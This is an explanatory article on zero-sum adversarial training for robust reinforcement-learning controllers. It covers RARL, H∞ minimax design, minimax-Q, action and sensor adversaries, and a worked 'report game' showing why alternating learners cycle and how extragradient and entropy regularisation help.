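# Zero-sum self-play for robust reinforcement learning when only the adversary sees the true state

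## The game between a controller and an adversary

Zero-sum self-play trains a controller to keep working under adverse conditions. The controller is a program that steers a system such as a walking robot or a car, and it learns by trial and error, usually in a simulator. A second program, the adversary, learns at the same time to disturb the system or its sensors within set limits. The adversary's reward is the negative of the controller's, which makes the game zero-sum. Training against the adversary is meant to help the controller also cope with slippery floors, worn parts and deliberate tampering, which a simple simulator leaves out.

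In one version of the method, the adversary sees the true state of the system and falsifies the sensor readings, while the controller sees only the false readings. Not all results about adversaries that push or shake the system apply to this version.

### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning divides time into steps. At each step the system has a *state*, which describes everything that matters for what happens next. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pinto, Davidson and colleagues, 2017) uses a simulated one-legged hopper whose state is a list of eleven numbers, including its joint angles and velocities. The controller chooses an action, such as how hard to drive each joint. The system then moves to a new state, with probabilities that depend only on the old state and the action, and the controller receives a reward, which is a single number. This arrangement is called a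 Markov decision process, or MDP.

A *policy* is the controller's rule for acting. It assigns to each state either one action (a deterministic policy) or a set of probabilities over actions (a randomised one). The *return* is the total reward over a run. Most work gives later rewards less weight using a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, so the return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a corridor of three cells, where a step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the walker in place, and reaching the right-hand cell earns a reward of 1. With γ = 0.9, the expected return is about 0.98 from the middle cell and 0.86 from the left one, because the same reward comes later from the left.

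An *observation* is the input the controller receives. In the simplest problems, it equals the state. With poor or partial sensors, it differs from the state, and a single observation may fit several states, so remembering earlier observations can help the controller.

In modern work the policy is usually a neural network, often trained with the *policy gradient*. The controller runs some episodes, and the algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make actions from high-return episodes more likely and actions from low-return episodes less likely. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) presents REINFORCE, one of the earliest such algorithms. Its update direction is the gradient of the log-probability of each action taken, summed over the episode and weighted by the episode's return. This update does not depend on what the reward represents, so the same algorithm can train an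 adversary when the reward's sign is flipped.

### Two learners and one reward

Pinto and colleagues train a controller, which they call the protagonist, against an adversary. At each step, the protagonist receives the reward r and the adversary receives −r. This makes the game *zero-sum*, meaning that the two rewards always add up to zero. Each player has its own network. The researchers hold the adversary's policy fixed while the protagonist trains for a number of rounds, then hold the protagonist's policy fixed while the adversary trains, and repeat.

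Garrido-Merchán explains that when both players see the state, freezing one player's policy makes that player part of the environment, so the other player faces an MDP that any single-agent algorithm can work on. The optimal policy in that MDP is called a *best response* to the frozen opponent. Training the opponent further changes the environment, and the best response may change too.

In this setting, "self-play" means that two different learners in opposed roles train against each other. The term usually refers to an agent's play against copies or past versions of itself, which is how *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) defines it. The well-known programs for Go and chess use that method, which works because both players have the same kind of task. The hopper's controller drives the joints while its adversary pushes on the foot, so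 a copy of one could not replace the other. Earlier papers also use the word in the wider sense. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning with Self-Play* (2020) applies it to zero-sum games with a separate policy for each player, and *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022) applies it to a procedure in which the agents take turns learning a best response to a fixed opponent.

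### Where the adversary can act

An adversary can attack the physical system, the controller's actions or the sensor readings. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of more than sixty tasks organized roughly this way, with a module for disturbances to each target. Its disturbances can also falsify the reward that the controller observes.

In the work of Pinto and colleagues, the adversary attacks the system by applying a two-dimensional force to a hopper's foot, to both feet of a two-legged walker, or to the centre of a pendulum that the controller has to balance. The next state depends on both players' actions. Both observe the current state before they act, so the controller knows where its body is however hard the adversary pushes.

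Tessler, Efroni and Mannor (2019), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control*, study two variants of a game in which the adversary can alter the controller's action before it is executed. In the first, the adversary's action replaces the controller's with probability α, which resembles an occasional sudden shove. In the second, the system always executes a blend of (1−α) times the controller's action plus α times the adversary's, which resembles a constant drag. They prove that a deterministic policy is enough against replacement, but that the controller may do strictly better by randomising against blending. The controller still sees the true state in both variants.

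Under a sensor attack, the controller no longer sees the true state. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) let the adversary replace the true state s that the controller would observe with any reading from a *perturbation set* B(s), typically a neighbourhood of s such as the error range of an instrument. The controller chooses its action based on this reading, but the system still evolves from the true state. They give the example of a car that plans its route from a false GPS position and drives into a wall. They call the model a state-adversarial MDP, or SA-MDP, and distinguish it from the games above, in which both players see the true state and the opponent's move can change it.

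A sensor adversary never touches the system, so it can do harm only through the actions the controller chooses. Zhang and colleagues demonstrate this in an environment with three states. The policy that is optimal without an adversary earns no reward once the adversary swaps the readings. A random policy, though worse when there is no adversary, earns the same reward as before because its actions don't depend on the readings.

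### The report game

A game with two states and a single step is enough to show the problem. In this *report game*, the state is 1 or 2 with equal probability. The adversary sees the state and reports either "1" or "2". The controller sees only the report and chooses action 1 or action 2. It earns 1 if the action matches the state and 0 otherwise.

Let p be the probability that the controller follows the report, the same for either report, and q the probability that the report is true, the same in either state. The controller can be right in two ways. It can follow a true report, which happens with probability pq, or it can do the opposite of a false one, which happens with probability (1−p)(1−q). With only two states, the opposite of a false report is the truth. The expected reward is therefore

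pq + (1−p)(1−q).

At the extremes, where neither player randomises, the rewards are these:

| | Report is true | Report is false |
|---|---|---|
| Controller follows the report | 1 | 0 |
| Controller does the opposite | 0 | 1 |

A controller that always trusts the report has p = 1 and an expected reward of q. It earns 1, the best possible result, if the sensor is always honest, but 0, which is worse than guessing, if the adversary always lies. A controller that always distrusts the report has p = 0, and it also earns 0 if the adversary always tells the truth.

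The expected reward equals (1−p) + q(2p−1), which gives the adversary's best response to any other p. If p is above 1/2, the reward rises with q, so the adversary always lies and the controller earns 1−p. If p is below 1/2, the adversary always tells the truth and the controller earns p. A controller that follows nine reports in ten is therefore guaranteed only 0.1, and one that follows six in ten is guaranteed 0.4. At p = 1/2 the term with q vanishes, so the reward is 1/2 whatever the adversary does. Because the formula is symmetric in p and q, the reward is also 1/2 whatever the controller does when q = 1/2.

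The pair p = q = 1/2 is an *equilibrium*: each policy is a best response to the other, so neither player gains by changing its policy alone. It is the only equilibrium, and its reward, 1/2, is the *value* of the game. In each of the four cells of the table, one player would gain by switching, so learners that always switch to the current best response cycle through the cells forever. Garrido-Merchán works through the same pattern in matching pennies, the textbook game in which one player wins if two coins show the same face and the other wins if they differ.

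We can also arrive at 1/2 by considering which player commits to a policy first. If the controller commits first and the adversary picks the reply that is worst for the controller, the best the controller can secure is the *max-min* value, the maximum over its own policies of the minimum over the adversary's. If the adversary commits first, the outcome is the *min-max* value, which is never lower than max-min because the controller can now choose its policy in response. If the controller may only pick a row of the table and the adversary only a column, max-min is 0 and min-max is 1, so whichever player moves second gets its best possible payoff. If each may randomise between its two options, both values are 1/2.

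Von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 shows that, in every finite zero-sum game between two players who may randomise, the most the controller can guarantee itself equals the least the adversary can hold it to. This amount is the value of the game. Pinto et al. and Tessler et al. draw on later extensions to games of many steps in which both players see the state. At an equilibrium of such a game, any controller earns at most the value against the equilibrium adversary, and the equilibrium controller earns at least the value against any adversary. An equilibrium of a zero-sum game is therefore also called a *saddle point*. The equilibrium controller is attractive for robust control because its minimum performance holds against every adversary within the limits, including those it never met in training. When the state is hidden and the game runs over many steps, what the controller can guarantee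 also depends on how much it remembers.

A controller's *nominal* return is its return with no adversary present, and its *worst-case* return is its return against the strongest permitted adversary. Moving from p = 1 to p = 1/2 raises the worst-case return from 0 to 1/2 but cuts the nominal return from 1 to 1/2. The equilibrium controller makes no use of a sensor that works perfectly when nobody tampers with it. It does no better than a controller that always chooses action 1, which is right in state 1 and wrong in state 2. The loss is this large because the adversary can report either reading in either state (in SA-MDP notation, B(1) = B(2) = {1, 2}). If B(s) contained only s, the adversary could not change the report, and the controller could trust it without lowering its worst-case return. Practical perturbation sets lie between these extremes, and their size determines how much of the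 sensor's information the controller can safely use.

A policy's *exploitability* is the amount that a best-responding opponent gains over the result at equilibrium. In the report game the worst-case reward is the smaller of p and 1−p, so the controller's exploitability is the distance between p and 1/2. It is 1/2 for a controller that always trusts the report and 0.4 for one that follows nine reports in ten. Exploitability can rarely be calculated exactly in larger games. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) point out that an exact best response requires a pass through the whole game tree, and they use search and reinforcement learning to train an approximate one instead. Their trained opponent learned to exploit even an AlphaZero-type agent, the kind of program that had mastered Go and chess through self-play. The equivalent test for a robust controller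 is to freeze it and train a new adversary against it from scratch. This test can only understate the controller's exploitability, because the new adversary may not have learned the best response.

Rewards logged during joint training cannot replace this test. Garrido-Merchán computes a value of 4.74 to the first player for a two-state zero-sum game, but that player earns 6.71 under one pair of policies. The surplus comes entirely from the second player's mistakes. In the report game, a fully trusting controller earns a perfect 1 in every episode against an adversary that has not yet learned to lie, but the controller's exploitability is as high as the game allows.

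## From worst-case control to a learned adversary, up to 2017

Control engineers designed controllers against an imagined opponent long before anyone trained an adversary. No real machine matches its designer's model exactly, so a controller has to work on a family of possible machines. Başar and Bernhard (2008), in *A General Introduction to Minimax (H∞-Optimal) Designs*, describe two approaches that dominated the 1960s and early 1970s. The sensitivity approach allowed for small deviations from a single model, and the linear-quadratic-Gaussian approach treated disturbances as random noise with a known bell-shaped distribution. In the same period, some researchers proposed minimising a cost under the worst possible disturbance and took the name "minimax controller" from statistical decision theory. Their early attempts produced no general design method. Başar and Bernhard attribute this to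 how undeveloped the theory of continuous-time games still was, especially on what each player knows.

Worst-case design later developed into H∞ ("H-infinity") control, which Başar and Bernhard treated as a game in *H∞-Optimal Control and Related Minimax Design Problems* (1991).

### Model error as an opponent's move

H∞ control treats the difference between model and machine as an external disturbance. Independent random noise describes this difference poorly, because a modelling error tends to push in the same direction repeatedly. For example, a robot that is heavier than its model sags at every step. *Robust Reinforcement Learning*, a 2000 conference paper by Morimoto and Doya, explains how H∞ control deals with such errors.

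Let w be the disturbance and z the error that the controller should keep small, for example a pendulum's distance from upright. The size of each signal is the square root of its total squared value over time. The H∞ norm is the largest ratio of the size of z to the size of w, over all disturbances. The designer looks for a controller that keeps this ratio at or below some number κ. (Morimoto and Doya write γ, the symbol used above for the discount factor.)

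The bound matters because a modelling error forms a loop. The error z passes through the unknown mismatch between model and machine and comes back as a new disturbance w, which causes more error. The small-gain theorem guarantees that the loop is stable if the mismatch amplifies signals by less than 1/κ, so the designer needs to know only how large the mismatch can be. With κ = 2, an error of size 1 comes back as a disturbance smaller than 1/2, which causes an error smaller than 1, so the signal shrinks with every trip round the loop.

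A game produces such a controller. The controller chooses its input to minimise the following quantity, and an opponent chooses w to maximise it:

∫ (|z|² − κ²|w|²) dt.

The opponent's score rises by one for each unit of squared error and falls by κ² for each unit of squared disturbance. If the system starts at rest and the opponent can never push its total score above zero, the total squared error is at most κ² times the total squared disturbance, which is the bound the designer wanted. A smaller κ reduces the opponent's penalty for disturbances and makes the guarantee stronger, but if κ is too small, no controller can meet it.

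For a linear system with quadratic costs, solving a matrix equation called the Riccati equation gives the best control and the worst disturbance, both of which are fixed linear functions of the state. Morimoto and Doya assume that the controller measures the whole state.

### Littman's Markov games

The H∞ calculation needs the equations of the system. *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Littman, 1994) shows how a player can instead learn a worst-case policy by trial and error. A Markov game is an MDP with an added opponent who has their own set of actions. Littman studies the zero-sum case and judges each policy by its result against its worst-case opponent, which is the max-min criterion of the report game.

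His algorithm adapts Q-learning, which estimates the return from taking action a in state s and then acting well, and picks the action with the highest estimate. Littman's version, minimax-Q, keeps a separate estimate Q(s, a, o) for each action o of the opponent. After every step it moves the estimate towards r + γV(s′), where s′ is the next state and the value of a state is

V(s) = max over π of min over o of Σₐ π(a) Q(s, a, o).

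Here π assigns a probability to each of the player's own actions. In each state, the algorithm thus uses linear programming to solve a small table game like the report game.

Littman tested this on a simplified soccer game on a grid of four by five squares. He trained four policies for a million steps each, with minimax-Q or ordinary Q-learning, and against either a random opponent or a second learner of the same kind. He then froze each policy and trained a new challenger to beat it. The percentages of completed games that the policies won were these:

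| Training | Against a random player | Against a hand-written player | Against its own challenger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q, random opponent | 99.3 | 48.1 | 35.0 |
| Minimax-Q, second learner | 99.3 | 53.7 | 37.5 |
| Q-learning, random opponent | 99.4 | 26.1 | 0.0 |
| Q-learning, second learner | 99.5 | 76.3 | 0.0 |

The two Q-learners that trained together produced the policy with the best record against the fixed opponents, but it won no games against its challenger. Littman attributes this failure largely to Q-learning's deterministic policies, since every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. He also warns that two Q-learners training together are prone to "locking up", where both stop improving too early. The minimax-Q policies should have broken even with their challengers but fell short, which Littman takes as a sign that a million steps were not enough.

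Littman had no proof at the time that minimax-Q converges. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, he recalls that he and Csaba Szepesvári later found one. He also learned that mathematicians had studied the same model since 1953 under the name stochastic games. In the retrospective, he points out a flaw in his test. An opponent has no reason to show the learner the whole game, so the learner may see only a small part of it in training and play very badly when a challenger leads it elsewhere.

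### A disturber that learns

Morimoto and Doya came to the problem from control theory. They published their method first in the conference paper of 2000 and then in a journal letter of the same title, *Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2005). The conference paper adds a term to the usual reward r, so that the controller maximises and a "disturber" minimises

r + κ²|w|².

The added term has the same role as the penalty on disturbances in H∞ control. A large disturbance adds to the controller's reward, so the disturber uses one only where the damage it does outweighs that addition.

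Morimoto and Doya's method trains an actor, a disturber and a critic at the same time from the same experience. The critic estimates the value of each state. The actor and the disturber each add random noise to their outputs to explore. When a step turns out better than the critic predicted, the actor shifts its policy towards the noise it just tried and the disturber shifts away from its own. When a step turns out worse, they do the reverse.

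The first test was a pendulum near its upright position, where the motion is almost linear and the Riccati equation gives the exact answer. Learning started from a controller that already kept the pendulum stable. The critic's estimates converged to the exact answer, and the actor and the disturber came close to it.

In the second test, the controller had to solve the nonlinear problem of swinging the pendulum up from below. It trained for 1,000 trials on a pendulum with a mass of 1 kg and a friction coefficient of 0.01. Morimoto and Doya then raised the mass to 3 kg and the friction coefficient to 0.3. The robust controller still swung the pendulum up, but a standard reinforcement learning controller failed. On the original pendulum, the standard controller did better, needing fewer swings. The comparison covers only one changed pendulum, but later experiments adopted its form, training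 the controller against a disturbing force and then testing it under changed physics.

### Why a force can stand for friction or mass

Pinto and colleagues extended this approach to neural networks and larger simulated robots in 2017, calling it Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (RARL). They wanted policies that carry over from a simulator to reality, or from carpet to ice. They represented all the differences as extra forces instead of training on many combinations of properties, because they considered it infeasible to list every property that might differ. For example, if the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, a force opposing the motion at the points of contact has the same effect.

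The argument for mass follows from Newton's second law. Suppose a simulated cart weighs 1 kg and the real one 1.5 kg, and a motor pushes each with 3 newtons. The simulated cart accelerates at 3 metres per second squared and the real one at 2. A force of 1 newton against the motor reduces the simulated cart's acceleration to 2 as well. A controller that copes with every force up to 1 newton can therefore cope with the heavier cart in this situation.

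The argument holds only if the adversary can apply the right force in the right place. RARL's adversary pushes the hopper's foot, but the mass test changes the mass of its torso, and a push on the foot cannot in general reproduce the effect of a heavier torso. The adversary can also apply forces that no change in mass or friction would cause, so part of the training prepares the controller for situations that never appear in the later tests.

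Pinto and colleagues also relate their method to optimising the worst percentile of outcomes. Training on the average over many possible versions of the physics can yield a policy that does well in most of them and fails badly in a few. A more cautious approach is to maximise the *conditional value at risk*, the average return over the worst share α of cases. With 100 simulated robots and α = 0.1, it is the average over the ten robots with the lowest returns. *EPOpt* (2016) does this directly by drawing many simulated systems from a distribution and training on the worst of them.

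RARL has no such distribution. Its adversary looks for forces that lower the protagonist's return, and Pinto and colleagues reason that the resulting episodes come from the bad end of the range. The force limit takes the place of α, and a stronger adversary corresponds to a lower percentile. They offer this as an intuition, without proof. Without a distribution over the physics, one cannot calculate which percentile a given force limit represents.

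### RARL step by step

In RARL, both players see the true state and receive opposite rewards. H∞ control penalizes disturbances, whereas RARL lets the adversary apply any force up to a hard limit without penalty.

In detail, the alternating training goes as follows:

1. Both policy networks start with random parameters.
2. The adversary's parameters stay fixed. The program runs a batch of episodes with both players acting, and keeps the states, the protagonist's actions and the protagonist's rewards.
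3. A policy-gradient algorithm uses these records to update the protagonist. Steps 2 and 3 repeat for a set number of iterations.
4. The protagonist's parameters stay fixed, and the adversary trains in the same way for its own set number of iterations, on new episodes.
5. The program returns to step 2. At the end of training, it outputs the latest version of each policy.

The policy-gradient algorithm is Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), which limits how far each update can change the policy. Both networks have two hidden layers of 64 units.

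RARL never computes an equilibrium. Pinto and colleagues note that exact methods would have to solve a matrix game for every data point, that the computation grows exponentially with the number of actions, and that the actions here, forces and joint torques, are continuous. They use approximate best responses to avoid this computation.

Each phase trains only one player and discards data that the other could have learned from. In *Adversary A3C for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Jia and Choset (2019) update both players from every batch, which roughly halves the number of episodes needed.

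### What the RARL experiments found

Pinto and colleagues used five tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo: the hopper, the walker, the pendulum (a pole on a moving cart), a second two-legged robot named HalfCheetah, and Swimmer, a chain of three links in a thick fluid. For each task, they used RARL to train 50 policies with different random seeds and compared them with policies trained by TRPO without an adversary. Training took 100 iterations for the pendulum and 500 for each other task.

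In the absence of any disturbance, the best policy from each method earned these rewards (mean ± one standard deviation):

| Task | TRPO alone | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| InvertedPendulum | 1000 ± 0 | 1000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah | 5093 ± 44 | 5444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper | 3614 ± 2.2 | 3590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d | 5418 ± 87 | 5854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy is about 7% better than the baseline's on HalfCheetah and 8% better on Walker2d, equal on the pendulum, and about 1% worse on Swimmer and Hopper. Pinto and colleagues nevertheless claim that RARL outperforms the baseline even without an adversary, based on the average over all 50 policies, which is higher for RARL on every task except the pendulum. Both results can hold if RARL mainly reduces the number of failed runs. On Hopper, the average rises and the spread between runs narrows, even though the best policy does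 not improve. The researchers also report that only a small fraction of ordinary training runs on the walker produce a stable gait.

To test the policies under attack, Pinto and colleagues froze each protagonist and trained a new adversary against it, as Littman had done with his challengers. RARL's policies kept more of their reward than the baseline's did. Pinto and colleagues report this result as curves, without numbers, and note that RARL's policies had trained against similar adversaries. The test therefore covers only attacks similar to those in RARL's training.

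Changes of mass and friction are a more independent test, because neither varied in training. The pendulum's mass in training was 4.89, and the torso masses were 6.36 for HalfCheetah and 3.53 for both Hopper and Walker2d. When tested over a range of other masses, RARL's policies earned more reward than the baseline's. They also earned more when friction changed for HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d. When mass and friction varied together for Hopper and HalfCheetah, RARL was ahead in most combinations. These results too appear only as graphs, which all omit Swimmer because mass and friction hardly affect it.

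Pinto and colleagues argue that a learned adversary is preferable to a random or fixed one, but their only baseline is training without any disturbance. Their experiments therefore don't show whether the benefit comes from an intelligent opponent or from disturbance of any kind. The adversary's behaviour gives some indirect evidence that it learned to do more than push at random. When the pendulum's cart moves fast under an upright pole, the adversary pushes in the direction of travel, so the cart has to speed up even more to keep the pole from falling. A push the other way would be easier to counter, because the protagonist could slow down. With the hopper, the adversary pushes horizontally while the robot is in the air. When the robot is on the ground, the adversary works against gravity and reduces the friction under the foot.

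### "Until convergence"

Pinto and colleagues write that the alternation repeats "until convergence", but they don't prove that it converges. The game has a value, but learners that take turns may not reach it. They can cycle, as in the report game, and the alternation can diverge even when the system is linear. In the experiments, training stops after a fixed number of iterations.

The researchers warn that very large forces bias the training episodes and make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong adversary can always prevent the protagonist from doing its task. *EPOpt* similarly reports that learning became unstable when it concentrated on a very small share of worst cases from the start.

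Other researchers soon raised objections. *Active Domain Randomization* (2019) argues that a trained RARL adversary is useless for training new controllers because it would overpower any beginner. *Fault-Aware Robust Control via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (2020) claims that RARL has a convergence problem, and objects that Pinto and colleagues tested only "soft" changes, such as friction and mass, and not harder cases such as a damaged joint. Researchers still use RARL as a point of comparison. *RobustRLlib* (2026), a software library for robust reinforcement learning, includes RARL with both the original TRPO and the newer algorithm PPO, and keeps the alternating blocks.

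### An adversary in the controller's own actions

Tessler, Efroni and Mannor began a parallel line of work in 2019 with action adversaries. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (2020) contrasts these with RARL, where someone has to choose the points on the robot at which the adversary acts, whereas an action adversary acts through the controller's own motors. The designer then sets only α, which is again either the probability that the adversary's action replaces the controller's or the adversary's weight in a blend of the two. But the controller learns to resist only disturbances that its own motors could produce.

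For replacement, Tessler and colleagues prove the convergence that RARL lacks. Their method first computes the controller's exact best response to the current adversary. It then finds the adversary's best one-step improvement and moves the adversary's policy a fraction η of the way towards it. The distance to the value of the game shrinks in every round by a factor of at least

1 − η + γη.

With γ = 0.9 and a full step (η = 1), each round multiplies the distance by 0.9, so reducing it to a hundredth of its initial value takes about 44 rounds. With η = 0.1, the factor is 0.99, and the same reduction takes about 460 rounds. Tessler and colleagues expect the smaller steps to be less sensitive to errors in the calculation.

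The proof relies on only one player's action taking effect at each step under replacement, so the adversary can choose its improvement without regard to the controller's current action. Under blending, both actions take effect at once, so each improvement requires solving a small game. The researchers still use the simpler method for blending, but call it a heuristic. They also call both variants heuristics once neural networks replace exact calculation. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025) later removed the second learner in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*. Their algorithm estimates the controller's return under the worst bounded change to each action, and they prove convergence for the exact version.

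Tessler and colleagues tuned their neural-network version on Hopper, with five seeds per setting, and tested it without an adversary on robots of unfamiliar mass. Replacement worked best with α between 0.1 and 0.15. Blending was often competitive, but small changes in the settings could radically alter its results. On most of the other MuJoCo tasks, both variants beat ordinary training, even when nothing disturbed the robot, but on InvertedPendulum replacement did worse. Tessler and colleagues suggest that the settings tuned on Hopper did not suit the pendulum, or that the adversary was too strong for the controller to learn to balance the pole.

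Better results in undisturbed conditions may come from exploration rather than robustness. When the adversary could replace the controller's actions, the controller beat the baseline even after Tessler and colleagues removed the random noise that normally makes a learner explore, so the adversary's interference was enough to make it try new actions. RARL's higher average rewards could have a similar cause, but Pinto and colleagues did not test this.

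According to the proof for replacement, the two players can swap roles without affecting convergence, but a further experiment contradicted this. The neural-network version normally updates the controller several times for each update of the adversary. When the researchers gave the adversary more updates than the controller, the controller's performance fell. They suggest this may have happened because the controller received fewer updates in total, or because the stronger adversary drove the pair faster towards a poor solution.

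## Why the two learners circle instead of settling

In the report game, RARL's alternating training can go on forever, even though every phase improves the learner it trains. The game has only two adjustable numbers, the probability p that the controller follows the report and the probability q that the report is true, so one can trace each step by hand.

### A loop of four best responses

Suppose that each phase lasts until the learner has found its exact best response, and that the controller begins by trusting every report. Training then goes as follows:

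1. The adversary learns to lie every time. The reward is 0.
2. The controller learns to do the opposite of the report. The reward is 1.
3. The adversary learns to tell the truth. The reward is 0.
4. The controller learns to trust the report. The reward is 1, and the next phase is step 1 again.

Wherever training stops, the controller either trusts every report or distrusts every report, and its exploitability is 1/2, the highest possible. Longer phases can't help, because the best responses are already exact. The average policy over the loop is much less exploitable, because it trusts reports half the time (p = 1/2), which is the equilibrium policy.

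### Small steps

Real training moves each policy a little at a time. To see what small steps do, measure both probabilities from the equilibrium, with x = p − 1/2 and y = q − 1/2. The expected reward pq + (1−p)(1−q) becomes

1/2 + 2xy.

The slope of the reward is 2y in the controller's direction and 2x in the adversary's. With a step size of 0.1, the controller moves up its slope by 0.2y and the adversary moves down its own by 0.2x. If both move at once, the new values are

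x′ = x + 0.2y and y′ = y − 0.2x.

This step is always at right angles to the line from the equilibrium to the current point, so it follows a tangent and ends outside the circle around the equilibrium on which it started. Each step turns the pair by about 11 degrees around the equilibrium and increases its distance from it by about 2% (a factor of √1.04). A full turn takes about 32 steps, over which the distance grows by a factor of 1.87.

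For example, if training starts at p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the distance grows from 0.1 to 0.19 after one turn. At the 86th step q reaches its limit of 1, and from then on the pair circles along the edge of the permitted range. A step size of 0.01 reduces the outward drift to about 6.5% per turn but does not remove it.

This would be hard to detect from the training log. At a distance d from the equilibrium, the reward differs from the value of the game by at most d². In the first turn, the reward stays within about 0.04 of 1/2, while the controller's exploitability peaks at more than four times that amount.

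If the learners instead take turns, one step each, the adversary responds to the controller's new policy and its update becomes y′ = y − 0.2x′. The quantity x² + 0.2xy + y² then stays constant, so the pair remains on one ellipse around the equilibrium and ends each full turn no closer to it and no further away. *Alternating Mirror Descent for Constrained Min-Max Games* (2022) likewise reports that alternating steps behave very differently from simultaneous ones in zero-sum games whose payoff, like 2xy, is linear in each player's variable.

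RARL updates each player many times before switching to the other. In the report game, a block of k steps has the same effect as one step k times as large, because the slope does not change while the opponent is frozen. With blocks of up to nine steps, the pair still follows an ellipse, though a more elongated one. With blocks of ten or more, the swings grow from almost any starting point until the probabilities hit 0 or 1, and training enters the loop of four, the worst possible cycle.

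### Looking ahead before each step

A small change to the update makes the pair spiral inwards. In the *extragradient* method, which Korpelevich introduced in 1976, each player first works out where an ordinary simultaneous step would take the pair. Both then return to the original point and make their actual step with the slopes from the predicted point. For the controller this gives

x′ = x + 0.2(y − 0.2x) = 0.96x + 0.2y.

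The same calculation for the adversary gives y′ = 0.96y − 0.2x. The extra terms pull both players towards the equilibrium:

| Update rule | New x | New y | Distance from equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simultaneous | x + 0.2y | y − 0.2x | grows 2.0% per step |
| Alternating | x + 0.2y | 0.96y − 0.2x | no change over a full turn |
| Extragradient | 0.96x + 0.2y | 0.96y − 0.2x | shrinks 1.9% per step |

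About 235 extragradient steps reduce the distance to a hundredth of its initial value. Each step needs the slopes at two points. *Optimistic* methods avoid the second calculation by using the previous slope as a forecast. They step along twice the current slope minus the previous one. In the report game, this also reduces the distance by about 2% per step.

The report game has one step and no changing state. Daskalakis, Foster and Golowich (2021), in *Independent Policy Gradient Methods for Competitive Reinforcement Learning*, examine whether the extragradient method still works in games with many steps, where both players see the state. The usual proof requires that the update direction never point away from the equilibrium, however far away the players are. They show that this condition fails even in a game with a single state that may repeat for several rounds. In their experiments, the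 method converged anyway, though in one case slowly and with oscillations. They left proving convergence as an open problem.

### The average policy and the last policy

On the alternating orbit, the adversary's y changes by −0.2x′ at every step, so the sum of the controller's deviations x′ is −5 times the total change in y. Because y stays within a narrow range, this sum is bounded, and the average deviation shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of steps. Starting from p = 0.6 and q = 0.5, the average of p over 1,000 steps is within about 0.0005 of 1/2. But p itself still swings between about 0.4 and 0.6, so the policy at the end of training, the *last iterate*, is no better than the first.

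Mertikopoulos, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2017), in *Cycles in adversarial regularized learning*, prove that this gap is general. They study learners that at each moment choose the policy with the highest total payoff so far, after subtracting a penalty that favours randomised policies. Such a learner has no *regret* in the long run, meaning that any shortfall between its average payoff and what the best single policy would have earned against the same opponent shrinks to zero. When both players in a zero-sum game have this property, their average policies approach an equilibrium.

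The policies themselves need not settle. If the game has an equilibrium in which both players use all their actions, as the report game does, the learners repeatedly return arbitrarily close to almost any starting point. The learning process preserves volume, so a cloud of different starting points can't shrink to a single point. A certain measure of distance from the equilibrium also never changes, so the learners can't drift away. By a theorem of Poincaré, any motion with these two properties keeps coming back. The result holds whichever penalty each player uses.

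The same learners converge when the game's only equilibrium is a pair of deterministic policies, so the cycling arises in games where the players have to randomise. A game about whether to believe a sensor is a natural example, because the adversary can easily deceive a fully predictable controller.

Mertikopoulos and colleagues model learning in continuous time and games as payoff tables without states. A table can in principle represent a game with hidden information if it has a row for every complete plan of the controller. A controller that remembers ten two-valued reports can see 2,046 different sequences of one to ten reports. If it chooses between two actions after each sequence, it has 2^2,046 deterministic plans. The theorem covers a table of that size, but the table is far too large to run the learning process on.

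A designer could save every policy produced during training and have the controller draw one at random at the start of each episode. This produces the average that the theory requires, but it means storing and running many networks. Later work on pools of past opponents uses the same idea. Other researchers have tried to make the last policy settle.

### Rewarding randomness

One way to do this is to reward each player for randomising. The usual measure of randomness is *entropy*, which is zero for a deterministic policy and highest when all actions are equally likely. Each player then maximises its payoff plus a weight τ times its entropy.

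Near the equilibrium of the report game, this adds a pull of 4τx towards the centre to the controller's slope, and a matching pull to the adversary's. With τ = 0.1 and a step size of 0.1, plain simultaneous steps become x′ = 0.96x + 0.2y and y′ = 0.96y − 0.2x, which are exactly the extragradient updates from the table. If the weight τ is below about 0.05, the pull is weaker than the outward drift, and the pair still spirals away.

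Cen, Wei and Chi (2021) combine the entropy bonus with looking ahead in *Fast Policy Extragradient Methods for Competitive Games with Entropy Regularization*. The game with the bonus has a single equilibrium, the *quantal response equilibrium*, in which better actions are more likely but every action has some probability. They prove that the last iterate converges to this equilibrium, and that each step with step size η multiplies a standard measure of distance between policies by at most 1 − ητ. If payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and τ = 0.1, the largest step size that their theorem allows for one version of the method gives a factor of about 0.95, so 95 steps reduce the distance to a hundredth of its initial value.

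The bonus can change the solution, though not in the report game, where the equilibrium is already as random as possible. If following a true report earned 3 instead of 1, the controller's best guarantee would be 0.75, at p = 0.25. With τ = 0.1, the learners would settle at p ≈ 0.28, which guarantees only 0.72. A smaller τ brings the result closer to the true equilibrium but slows convergence.

Cen and colleagues prove their main result for payoff tables and extend it to Markov games, where both players see the state. Their bound on the number of iterations for Markov games grows with 1/(1−γ)³, where γ is the discount factor, so raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 multiplies the bound by 1,000. For payoff tables, they also assume that each player receives the exact expected payoff of every action, whereas a robot learning from a limited number of noisy episodes can only estimate these payoffs.

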